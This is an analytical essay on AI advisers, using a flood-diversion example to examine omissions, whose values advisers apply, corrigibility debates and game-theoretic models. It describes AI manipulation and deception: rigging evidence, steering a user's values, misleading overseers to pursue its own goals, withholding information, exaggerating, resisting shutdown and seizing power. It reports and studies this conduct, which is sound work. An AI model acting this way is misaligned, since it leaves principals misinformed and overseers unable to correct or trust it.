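The rankings depend heavily on the values listed for each action. When people checked 150 of the dilemmas, they generally agreed that the listed values supported the actions, with an average score of 4.25 out of 5. Their agreement doesn't show that a model chose an action because of those values. A model might refuse to leak a file because leaking is illegal, and the refusal would still be counted as favoring privacy. The dilemmas also have the model make the decision, while an adviser can describe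 both actions and leave the choice to someone else.

### Where the developers' rules run out

Developers give their models some guidance on how to handle these conflicts. OpenAI trains its models to follow a published document called the Model Spec, and Anthropic has published what it calls a constitution for Claude. If such a document specified exactly how to resolve every conflict, an AI adviser would be applying the developer's values, much as the flood authority's adviser could apply national guidance.

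Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for conflicts that the rules don't resolve. They started with 3,307 values that Claude had expressed in real conversations, sampled 150,000 random pairs, and had AI models write a request for each pair that put the two values in conflict. They also added versions in which the user clearly favoured one of the values. This produced more than 410,000 requests, and the main results come from a varied subset of about 300,000.

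Twelve models answered the requests: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. Claude 4 Opus scored each answer on two values, from 0 (strongly opposed) to 6 (strongly favoured). The researchers calculated the standard deviation of the twelve scores for each value and used the larger of the two as the measure of disagreement. They counted disagreement as high from 1.5, the result if six models scored 1 and six scored 4. More than 220,000 requests produced significant disagreement between at least two models, and more than 70,000 produced it among most of the models.

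One request raises the question of what an adviser should volunteer. A user has to address a company's board in half an hour and wants a paragraph saying that moving its computing to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs, with no caveats. A model that complies leaves the board, which like the farmers isn't part of the conversation, without a warning it might want, but adding the caveat overrides an explicit instruction.

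The researchers compared the answers of the five OpenAI models with OpenAI's own rules, using three other models as judges and taking the majority view.

| Requests sampled | All five models complied | None of the five complied |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among OpenAI models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

Zhang and colleagues argue that if five quite different answers all break the rules, the rules are probably at fault, and they found examples of two principles contradicting each other. A shared flaw in OpenAI's training could also explain some of these failures. Any two of the judges agreed only about 70% of the time. Much of their disagreement came from reading the same principle differently, as one would expect from Hart's example of vehicles in the park.

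For some requests, the models gave very different answers that all complied with the rules, so they had to choose among permitted responses. Where the rules were unclear, models from the same company tended to favour the same values. Claude models favoured ethical responsibility, Gemini favoured emotional depth, and the OpenAI models and Grok favoured efficiency. Differences between companies were less consistent for business effectiveness, personal growth and social equity.

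This supports the modest form of the fifth step. When users and developers haven't said what should take priority, models still apply priorities, which differ by company, presumably because of training. But the researchers wrote the requests to force conflicts between priorities, so the 70,000 divisive requests don't show how often ordinary users encounter such conflicts. All twelve models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may have different priorities.

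Rules about volunteering information differ in how much judgment they require from the model. To follow a rule against stating falsehoods, a model mostly needs evidence and a standard for how much is enough. A rule to give emergency numbers to anyone in physical danger also requires little judgment, because the developer has already decided that danger to life justifies an interruption. But to follow a rule to mention whatever the user would want to know, a model needs an accurate picture of the user's values. A rule to raise serious concerns requires it to decide what is serious and whether harm to people outside the conversation counts. Even a rule to stay neutral on controversial questions requires it to decide which questions are controversial and which positions deserve a hearing. For example, an adviser that didn't consider the farmers might treat diverting a river onto farmland as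 an engineering question.

### Warnings that nobody asked for

A travel agent may face a problem like the flood adviser's, because a trip can harm animals that have no say in the booking. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026) tests whether ten models consider animal welfare without being prompted to. The paper repeats the test with an ethical framing in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives a model.

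The ethical prompt raised the scores of GPT-5.5, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5.2 by 69 to 77 percentage points, those of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two DeepSeek-V4 models by 47 to 55 points, and that of Gemini 2.5 Flash by 44. Without the prompt, the first three models can't have scored above 31%. Choosing at random would have scored more than 54%, since GPT-4.1 scored 54% with the prompt and was still significantly below chance. So the three models did worse than chance without the prompt, perhaps because the harmful attractions seemed to match the requests best.

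These models could evidently take animals into account, but by default they mostly didn't. A short instruction was enough to change the result, which supports the case for letting principals set an adviser's priorities. It also shows how much depends on someone thinking to give that instruction. The large gains may have come partly from a strong hint about what was being tested. A booking test also can't show whether a model would have mentioned the animals to a traveller who was making the choice herself.

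*ProactBench* (2026) is designed to avoid such hints. One AI plans the conversation and fixes the scoring rules before the tested model replies, while another plays the user. The tested model sees only an ordinary conversation. Its reply counts as proactive if it addresses a need that the conversation implies but nobody has stated. In the paper's example, a user asks for a quick idea of what goes into a design review for a small street project and mentions in passing that the coordinator is away. She hasn't asked who will take responsibility or keep the work on schedule, but the coordinator's absence makes both uncertain.

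This tests how well the adviser can work out what a user needs from what she says. The flood authority's question doesn't imply that there are farms, so an adviser could do well on such a test and still leave out the fields.

*Thinking Is Not Telling* (2026) uses a standard that covers facts the user couldn't have hinted at. Its coding scheme for customer service agents marks a consequence as missing if it exists and the agent doesn't disclose it when the user has to decide. For someone returning a purchase, this might be the size of the refund or how long it will take. The scheme also covers rules the customer probably doesn't know and useful data the agent could have looked up. It works well for a shop because the customer's decision has a limited set of consequences, mostly involving money and time. Applied to the flood, it would cover every consequence that exists, including the drowned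 fields, the delayed wedding and the migrating goose.

Medical professionals can identify which omissions are dangerous. *Large Language Models as Information Sources* (2025) reports that experts on partner violence consider a safety plan a priority and regard advice without one as harmful. Participants in the study also noted that the lists chatbots often produce may seem to rank information by importance even when nobody intended a ranking.

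*Disentangling Prompt Element Level Risk Factors for Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026) found that models were more likely to omit information from mental health replies when users described their situation at greater length or when the prompt expressed severe distress. These are associations, and the longer prompts also tended to be harder to read and more ambiguous. If the pattern holds for other kinds of advice, tests with short, clear questions will make advisers look more forthcoming than they are. A flood official typing everything she knows at midnight will probably write a prompt more like a distressed user's than a typical test question. The paper recommends checking replies against lists of safety information that clinicians help to write.

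Researchers have also trained a system to decide when to show people information. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) proves that when the budget for disclosure is limited, the best policy is to show information only if its value passes a threshold, like the one for telling the flood authority about the fields. In experiments on standard datasets, this policy did better than showing everything or nothing. In two studies with people, results could be better when the learned policy chose what to show than when people chose for themselves, though the advantage varied with the task. People may also have followed information less closely when it arrived automatically than when they asked for it.

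An unrequested warning may therefore carry less weight than an answer, even when it is more useful. The learned policy also depends on how bad its designers consider each kind of error, just as the value of knowing what was in the fields depended on how much the farmland mattered.

### How to test for omissions

All these tests of whether a model gives unrequested information need a standard for what it should have said, set by clinicians, an AI planner or the designer of a scoring system. Researchers could learn more about how the adviser itself weighs facts by comparing how it treats matched facts, without first deciding which ones deserve a mention.

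In the flood case, researchers could give a model a fifty-page file on the valley and ask for a 200-word briefing on how to protect the village. One page would describe a loss from diverting the river. The loss would fall on farmers in some versions and on hotel owners in others, but its probability, cost and position in the file would stay the same. The researchers would count how often the briefings mentioned the loss. They would then ask the model what else the diversion would flood, to check that it could find the fact when asked. About 400 briefings for each version would usually be enough to detect a difference of ten percentage points.

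The researchers could then vary the size of the loss until the model mentioned it half the time. Suppose that happened at £20,000 for hotels but £100,000 for farms. If the model mentioned a risk whenever the expected loss outweighed the attention it took up, it would be giving a pound lost by a farm one fifth the weight of a pound lost by a hotel. The researchers would have measured this weighting without asking the model about its values or relying on the reasons it gives.

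Telling the model that the authority counts farm and hotel losses equally would test whether the principal can correct this weighting. If the two thresholds converged, the model had been filling a gap in its instructions. If a farm loss still had to be larger than a hotel loss before the model mentioned it, the model wasn't fully applying the priorities it had been given.

The same method would work for testing which options a model suggests and what its summaries omit. The file could include enough information to work out that moving the animals first would be best, and researchers could see whether the model suggested this more often for racehorses than for cattle of equal value. They could also ask for shorter and shorter summaries of the file and record which losses the model left out first.

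A difference between farms and hotels might still have a factual explanation. For example, the model might predict that hotel owners are more likely to sue the authority, or that a flooded hotel would put more people out of work. The researchers could state in the file that both groups have the same legal rights and employ the same number of people, then check whether the difference remains.

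## Whether the adviser must share the values it applies

An adviser can apply values that aren't its own. This is an objection to the last step of the argument, that the arrangement is only as safe as the adviser's values are good. For example, if tests showed that a model gave farm losses less weight than hotel losses, its developers might be able to change its advice without making it care about farmers.

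### Recommending a steakhouse

An adviser can apply a model of values it doesn't hold. A hotel concierge who has been vegetarian for twenty years can still tell a guest where to find the best steak in town, because he has listened to hundreds of guests and knows which kitchen overcooks the meat.

The concierge's model of the guest has to be accurate about things the guest hasn't mentioned, such as whether he would mind an hour's wait or want to know that the restaurant failed a hygiene inspection last spring. Philosophers disagree about how well an outsider can predict such judgments. John McDowell argued in 1981 that nobody can learn to apply a word like "cruel" to new cases just by matching factual features, because they also need to see the point of the word as its users do. Bernard Williams accepted much of this, but thought that a sympathetic observer, such as an anthropologist, could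 see the point without sharing the values. The concierge seems to be an observer of this kind, and an AI adviser could be one too.

The guest also needs the concierge to have a reason to use the model faithfully. He may take pride in his work, be fond of the guest, or hope for a tip. These motives are his own, so an adviser that applies someone else's values still needs at least one value of its own. One might be enough, but it has to motivate good advice even when nobody is checking. A concierge who only wants a tip has no reason to do better than the guest can notice. He could send a guest who leaves town tomorrow to a mediocre steakhouse that pays him a commission, because the guest won't hear about the better one. An AI adviser trained on users' ratings could have the same weakness, since officials can't mark down an answer for leaving out fields they have never heard of.

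### The billionaire's photo albums

Many researchers think the right motive for such a system is corrigibility, a disposition to keep the principal informed and in control. Stuart Armstrong doubts that this avoids the problem of human values. In *The limits of corrigibility*, he imagines the valet of an ageing billionaire who is writing his will. The billionaire asks for the family photo albums to help him divide his money among his grandnephews, but he won't have time to look through all the albums. The valet could change the will by putting a few good or bad photos of one grandnephew on top. A better valet would pick a representative selection, or ask which qualities the billionaire wants to reward and pick photos relevant to them.

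Armstrong then makes the valet's job harder. Suppose the billionaire says he cares only about kindness, but the valet knows he also likes flattery and would admit it after gentle coaxing. It isn't clear whether the valet should coax him or, if he doesn't, whether he should include photos of flattering nephews. Or suppose the billionaire is going senile and wants to decide as he would have in his prime, but misremembers what he was like. Or suppose he wants to leave the money to a good charity, has only vague ideas about what makes a charity good, and asks the valet to teach him. The valet could steer him towards charities that have low administrative costs, or that focus on animals, health or poor countries, and any of these would fit his ideas.

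A rule against lies, threats and emotional abuse wouldn't solve this, because an AI that could talk anyone into anything in an hour's pleasant conversation could get the same results without breaking the rule. Armstrong concludes that strong corrigibility has to depend on outcomes. The AI must compare what the person ends up believing and valuing with what they ideally would have believed and valued, so it must work out what they truly value. He allows some shortcuts, such as aiming for a range of acceptable outcomes, but thinks most of the work of finding the person's values would remain. He asks why an AI that had done that work shouldn't pursue those values directly.

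One answer is that the billionaire may want to write his own will, even if the valet would write a better one. The amount of work also depends on the decision. The flood authority's adviser could recommend moving the animals before diverting the river with only a rough idea of how much the officials valued farmland. Teaching someone what to care about leaves much more room for influence than helping with one decision. Armstrong says his claim matters most for powerful AIs making long-term decisions. He thinks weaker forms of corrigibility could still be useful, like training wheels, while people work out something better.

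### Whether errors correct themselves

Paul Christiano, whose plan for building safe AI had prompted the post, replied in the comments. He thinks corrigibility depends on what an AI is trying to do. If asked whether he wanted his AI to try to change his values without his knowledge, he would say no, however pleasant the conversation. He could also ask the AI what it was trying to achieve. If it said it wanted him to believe something, he would tell it to stop, and it would. An AI that wanted to carry on would have to lie, then tell more lies as he asked related questions. Christiano therefore expects little middle ground between a corrigible AI and one engaged in elaborate deception.

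This is why he thinks corrigibility has a "basin of attraction". A ball placed anywhere in a bowl rolls to the bottom. Similarly, a roughly corrigible AI would reveal its mistakes and accept corrections, which would make it more corrigible, so its values wouldn't have to be exactly right at the start.

Armstrong answered that true statements can mislead too. A valet who had rigged the albums could truthfully say he was helping the billionaire write the best will he could. Another commenter thought that almost anything the valet taught about charities would be corrigible if he had no ulterior motive. The valet could stress administrative costs because the billionaire is frugal, but not because they make charities easier for the valet to compare. Ideally, he would also describe the arguments that might persuade the billionaire and ask which kind he would like to hear.

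Wei Dai, another participant, described a failure in which the AI has no ulterior motive. It openly tells Christiano that he should probably value something he doesn't, and offers to go through the arguments on both sides. It answers every question truthfully, but it gives certain kinds of moral argument too much weight and explains them so well that they become very convincing. Christiano ends up with a mistaken value, and his questions never reveal anything wrong.

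Once this has happened, the AI has no reason to change him back. Christiano said that a corrigible AI should serve the user as he is now, because an AI that served the original user wouldn't have a basin of attraction. Dai pointed out that the AI can then move the basin by changing the user. He worried that small errors in its understanding of how people want their values to develop could compound.

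Suppose an official starts by counting farmland in full. Her adviser's explanations are honest but slightly favour the village, so each conversation reduces the weight she gives farmland by 2%. The adviser updates its model of her every time, so the model stays accurate. After eighty conversations she counts farmland at about one fifth. Before then, she would have switched from preferring to move the animals first to preferring to divert the river at once. If the adviser's errors were as likely to favour the farms as the village, the typical change after eighty conversations would be only about 18%. Armstrong thought the techniques he was working on could at best turn an AI's influence into random drift of this kind.

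The official could detect a steady drift in her priorities by writing them down every few months and comparing the lists. She would then have to decide whether they changed because she had learned something or because the adviser had steered her.

Dai also worried that if people have little idea how they want their values to develop, the AI's own tendencies would largely determine which values they ended up with. This is the fifth step of the argument, applied to a system that is trying hard to leave its user in control.

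Christiano accepted that these are real problems and that corrigibility doesn't solve them, but gave them a lower priority. He suggested that changes in work, schooling, family life and religion over the past few centuries may have altered people's values more than AI will, and in ways they wouldn't have endorsed. He also said he wasn't hoping for an AI that eliminated moral error. Dai replied that he wanted only an AI as competent at moral philosophy as at science and persuasion. They disagreed mainly about how big the problem is, and neither measured it.

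### Corrigibility as the only goal

Max Harms wants corrigibility to be an AI's only basic goal. In *0. CAST*, the overview of a series of essays, he warns against training an AI to be corrigible as one of several desirable properties, because any other goal can give it a reason to resist correction. For example, an AI that also wanted to protect farmers might mislead officials who were about to flood the farmers' land.

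Such an AI might still volunteer a good deal. In an example from Potham and Harms, the principal asks for maximum profits, and the AI asks over what period, which methods it must avoid, and whether it should flag harm to outsiders. A flood adviser that asked the last question could lead officials to think of the farmers, even though it did not care about them. Potham and Harms also want the AI to reveal its reasoning, uncertainties and possible flaws without being asked. The flood adviser might therefore tell the officials that it had cut forty items from its briefing, and offer them the list.

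Harms's short stories about Cora, an imaginary corrigible agent, show where this motive isn't enough. When Cora notices that a factory she built is accumulating toxic waste, she tells her principal, explains the options and leaves the decision to him, although she suspects he will ignore the problem. But when she discovers a cheap treatment for stomach ulcers while looking for ways to make money, she doesn't mention it, because it wouldn't be profitable, she doesn't care about the patients, and telling him would take up his attention. He finds out by reading her journal and orders her to mention such things in future. In another story he tells her to kill a burglar, and she warns him that he won't be able to undo it, then obeys.

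Harms presents the ulcer treatment and the burglar as downsides of his proposal. Cora reports the waste because it results from her own work and her principal may want to correct it. The treatment matters only to strangers, so she has no reason to mention it until he gives her one. On the middle reading of the argument's conclusion, an adviser with an accurate model of its principal would know whether he cared about ulcer patients and tell him if he did. Cora might not tell him, because she isn't trying to satisfy his preferences. So an adviser devoted to keeping its principal in control could still leave out something he would have wanted to know.

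The evidence that anyone can build such a system is thin. Potham and Harms propose experiments but report no results, and Harms told the podcaster Robert Wiblin in October 2025 that there had been essentially no empirical work on the idea. Harms has also found serious flaws in his own case for it. He proposed that the AI maximise a mathematical measure of its principal's power, but later realised that this could lead the AI to ruin the universe. He also now thinks that the picture of a ball in a bowl makes the task look too easy, because small adjustments might never make a nearly corrigible AI fully corrigible. Even if it behaves almost correctly, it may need a completely different design.

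### What a small difference costs

Dai's adviser answers every question truthfully. In 1982, the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel studied an adviser that says whatever will produce the result it wants. The person it advises knows this, and knows exactly how the adviser's aims differ from their own.

Suppose the best share of the river to divert, by the flood authority's priorities, is *θ*. It is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and only the adviser knows it. If the authority diverts a share *a*, it loses (*a* − *θ*)². The adviser loses (*a* − *θ* − *b*)², so it always wants to divert *b* more than the authority does. This difference is its bias.

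If *b* is 0.05 and the authority believes whatever it hears, an adviser that knows the best share is 0.40 will say 0.45. Once the authority learned to subtract 0.05, the adviser would say 0.50, and exact reports would soon carry no information. Vague reports can remain informative, because an adviser that exaggerates must name the next category, which may move the decision further than it wants.

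Each category covers a range of values of *θ*, and the authority responds to it by choosing the middle of the range. At the boundary between two categories, the adviser must find both responses equally attractive, so its favourite share must lie halfway between them. This makes each range 4*b* wider than the one below it. If there are *N* categories and the narrowest has width *w*, their widths add up to 1:

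N·w + 2N(N − 1)b = 1

Since *w* must be greater than 0, the adviser can use *N* categories only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1. With a bias of 0.05, it can use at most three. "Low" means the best share is up to 0.13, "medium" means 0.13 to 0.47, and "high" means above 0.47. In response, the authority diverts about 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73 of the river, respectively. An adviser that knows the best share is 0.40 would prefer 0.45, but it says "medium" because 0.30 is closer to 0.45 than 0.73 is.

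| Adviser's bias | Most categories it can use | Authority's typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.18 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0.29 |

The typical error is the square root of the average loss. With one category, the adviser says the same thing whatever it knows, so the authority learns nothing. With a bias of 0.05, the authority's typical error is more than 0.10. The authority would do better to let the adviser decide, because the adviser would divert exactly 0.05 too much. This is a difficulty for anyone who wants an adviser so that people can keep the decision.

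Crawford and Sobel's result depends on the authority being unable to check what the adviser says. If the authority could check, the adviser might have trouble even staying silent, for a reason Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately explained in 1981. Suppose the adviser wants to divert the river and has a certified estimate of the farm losses. If it withholds the estimate, sceptical officials will assume the losses are heavy, so it has to produce any estimate that shows lighter losses than they would assume. But officials can only draw this conclusion if they know there is an estimate to ask for, so the adviser's silence won't seem suspicious to officials who have never thought about the fields.

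An honest adviser with the wrong priorities causes a different problem, because it may leave out a subject that seems unimportant to it. Officials then have no figure to correct and may have no reason to distrust the adviser. When the adviser and the authority have already agreed on the question, as in Crawford and Sobel's model, an honest adviser asked for the best share by the authority's priorities gives the exact figure. If it gives the share it prefers instead, officials who know its bias can subtract it. A moderate difference in values may do no harm if both sets of values make the same facts worth mentioning.

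### When nobody knows whose side the adviser is on

In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) consider an AI whose goals may be identical to its user's or exactly opposed to them. In one of their examples, a risky treatment would help 40% of patients. Treating a patient who needs it is worth 1, treating one who doesn't is worth −1, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 0. The doctor doesn't know which patients need the treatment. She can let the AI use another attribute, such as each patient's heartbeat pattern, but only the AI knows how that attribute relates to need.

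The doctor can catch the AI lying if its report contradicts the 40% figure, but some false reports are consistent with that figure. Suppose the attribute divides the patients into groups of 40% and 60%, and everyone who needs treatment is in the smaller group. A hostile AI could report that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and two-thirds of the larger group do. The overall rate would still be 40%, so the doctor would treat the entire larger group, and none of them would benefit.

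The doctor can protect herself by choosing an attribute that singles out fewer patients. If it picks out just under 20%, the AI can't persuade her to treat the rest. She would treat them only if at least half of them needed it, which would mean that more than 40% of all patients needed treatment.

| Patients the attribute singles out | Best case | Worst case | Best choice if the chance of a hostile AI is |
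|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | above one half |
| Just under 20% | 0.2 | −0.2 | between one third and one half |
| 40% | 0.4 | −0.6 | below one third |

If only 30% of patients needed treatment, the intermediate choice would be best only when the two kinds of AI were equally likely. Otherwise the doctor should trust the AI fully or ignore it. Fudenberg and Liang also let her limit how strongly the attribute can predict need. When no more than a third of patients need treatment and she is moderately worried about the AI, she should choose evidence that can show that a patient definitely needs treatment but never that a patient doesn't.

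These results suggest that a principal can depend less on an adviser's values by limiting how much its reports can change. The doctor can do this because she already knows the question and has reliable statistics. The flood authority could protect itself from lies about the fields by keeping the land register from its adviser, but then the adviser couldn't warn anyone about the fields. The results also don't depend on why the friendly AI is friendly, since its reports would be the same whether it cared about patients or only about serving the doctor.

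### The values of a public role

If an adviser faithfully serves officials who care nothing for farmers, it will have no reason of its own to mention the farmers' fields. One response is that officials, unlike ordinary clients, act for the public, so an adviser could apply the standards of their job instead of their personal preferences.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend something like this for AI in general. They argue that developers should align each system with standards that suit its social role, such as that of an assistant, rather than with people's preferences, and that the people it affects should agree on those standards. A flood adviser's standards might require it to mention any serious loss to residents, whatever the officials on duty thought of those residents. The adviser would follow these standards much as a conscientious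 civil servant follows a code of conduct, without having to develop its own view of justice.

Standards for a public role may differ from ordinary moral standards. Schroeder, in *Thinking about Values in Science*, distinguishes ethical standards, which concern what is actually good or right, from political ones, which concern what a public body may legitimately do. An official may have excellent moral reasons to promote a religion, and could do so as a private citizen, but doing so in office would be illegitimate. Governments may also do things that individuals may not. A doctor must get a patient's consent before exposing him to a risk, but a government that needed every citizen's consent couldn't set a speed limit or allow any pollution.

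According to Schroeder, a government toxicologist should probably make value judgments that are politically legitimate, while a scientist who pays for research out of personal interest should follow ethical standards. Most scientists are between these two cases, for example because they have academic freedom but receive public money. An AI adviser would often be in between too, if a private company built it and a public authority used it. Schroeder thinks political standards should guide scientists in most of their value judgments, but he presents this as his opinion and leaves the arguments to future work.

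The two kinds of standard also require different evidence. Someone who wants an ethical answer can start by asking what farmers deserve, while someone who wants a legitimate one usually has to start by finding out what the public values. Schroeder notes that political philosophers may then discount values that rest on ignorance, give more weight to values a majority has suppressed, and exclude a wish to violate other people's rights. An adviser could learn much of what it needs from surveys and statutes, but somebody would have to decide which values to discount.

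In the flood case, both standards would probably require the adviser to mention the fields. They could require different things if the farmland lay across a national border. The farmers would be badly affected, but that alone doesn't give them a political right to a say. Schroeder's example is a foreign pesticide manufacturer, which has a lot at stake in American environmental policy but no claim to a vote on it. An adviser that followed only the rules of the authority's role might therefore disregard the foreign farmers' losses, while one that followed ethical standards would still count them.

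An adviser can't get all its values from a role. A private landowner deciding whether to protect her orchard holds no office, and some offices have bad rules. If the authority's rules excluded tenant farmers, an adviser that followed them faithfully would exclude those farmers too. To object, it would need a separate standard for judging the rules.

### Means and ends

Aristotle thought that advising well required such a standard. In book 6 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he distinguishes practical wisdom from cleverness, the ability to find and carry out whatever achieves a given aim. Cleverness is admirable if the aim is noble, but otherwise it is villainy. Aristotle doesn't count it as good deliberation when a bad man calculates perfectly how to get what he wants, because the result is a great evil. He concludes that nobody can be practically wise without being good, since vice gives people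 a false view of the ends they reason from.

Aristotle was describing humans, whose greed or cruelty affects what they notice. An AI's motives and perceptions may be easier to separate. Some of the models that usually ignored animal welfare when booking trips did much better after a short ethical instruction, so they could recognise the harm but didn't act on it by default. If a system can recognise what a good person would notice without being motivated by it, an instruction might be enough to make the system mention it. But a principal with bad aims might choose a different instruction.

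Suppose an official wants to flood the farms because their owners campaigned against her. An adviser that shared her ends could tell her that opening the east sluice would flood them faster. If she cared about winning the next election, it might warn her that she would lose. It couldn't tell her that revenge is a bad reason to destroy someone's livelihood. An adviser that told her this would be relying on something other than her ends, such as the law, the duties of her office, its developers' instructions or its own moral views.

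An adviser that takes all its ends from the principal can correct her means but not her ends. To correct her ends, an adviser needs values from another source, and the quality of its advice then depends on how good those values are. This is a dilemma for anyone who hopes that advisers without good values can make people wiser.

The first kind of adviser can still correct some bad aims, using only ends the person already has. People often want one thing for the sake of another. If the official wants revenge because she wants respect, the adviser can point out that flooding the farms will make people despise her. It can also remind her that she prides herself on being fair, and let her notice the conflict. This works on people whose bad aims conflict with something else they care about, which probably includes most people some of the time.

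The principal can also ask for criticism based on values other than her own. In a calm moment, the official might tell her adviser to object whenever she seemed cruel by the standards of a religious tradition or of a colleague she admires. She would have chosen to hear these objections, and she could cancel the arrangement. This seems the best way out of the dilemma for a principal who doubts her own judgment, but Leong's reckless principals are the least likely to ask for it. If their recklessness doesn't conflict with anything they care about, only an adviser with different values will tell them that their aims are reckless, and they may well choose another adviser.

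### Refusing advice

A defender of advisers could reply that an adviser doesn't need especially good values, because people can refuse its advice. If it recommended drowning the village to save a wetland, the officials would say no. A machine with the same values and direct control of the floodgates would be far more dangerous.

Officials can limit the harm a bad adviser does by refusing its advice, much as the doctor's statistics limit the harm a hostile AI can do. This works when they can recognise a bad recommendation, as they usually can when it is outrageous. But they can't reject a plan for being worse than one they have never heard of, and when the adviser leaves something out, they have nothing to refuse. The power to refuse also doesn't help an official whose priorities have shifted a little with each conversation, because by then she may sincerely agree with the advice.

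In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith gives a different reason to think AI systems can be safe without good values. He is replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that AIs will develop strange motives and that a superintelligent AI with such motives would take over the world and make it worthless. Carlsmith accepts that slightly wrong values could be disastrous in an AI that reshaped the whole future to satisfy them. But he thinks developers should aim for AIs that follow instructions safely. These AIs need a strong aversion to "rogue" actions, such as resisting shutdown or seizing power, but they needn't want the same future as people do.

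These motives would apply to actions rather than their results. Carlsmith compares them to a strict personal rule against lying. Someone who follows the rule refuses to lie now, even if telling the truth will lead her to tell five lies later, because she isn't trying to minimise the number of lies. Similarly, an AI would choose actions according to whether they followed its instructions, and would let people switch it off even though it couldn't follow any instructions afterwards. Carlsmith thinks its concepts could be quite unlike a human's, as long as it behaved safely in the dangerous situations it actually met, just as an image classifier can be reliable enough to use while making mistakes no person would make.

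He warns that strange motives would make an AI's behaviour harder to predict in new situations. He also expects people to want some AIs to pursue long-term goals, which could give those AIs reasons to look for ways around their own rules. He considers it extremely dangerous to rely on strange motives to restrain AIs that are smarter than people. His argument isn't specifically about advisers.

Developers might, however, train an adviser to follow a rule about its actions, such as never withholding a fact to change the principal's decision. The adviser that counted farmland three times over, and so had reason to hide what was in the fields, would then have to tell the officials even though it expected to dislike the result. If the rule held, it would also remove the strategic silence that Grossman and Milgrom studied, and a similar rule against shading the truth would prevent the exaggeration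 that Crawford and Sobel studied. An adviser could follow both rules without sharing the officials' values or having good ones.

An adviser that counted farmland at one fifth could follow both rules and still leave out the fields. It would have used the space for something it considered more important, without trying to change the decision or hide anything, and it would tell the officials about the crops if they asked.
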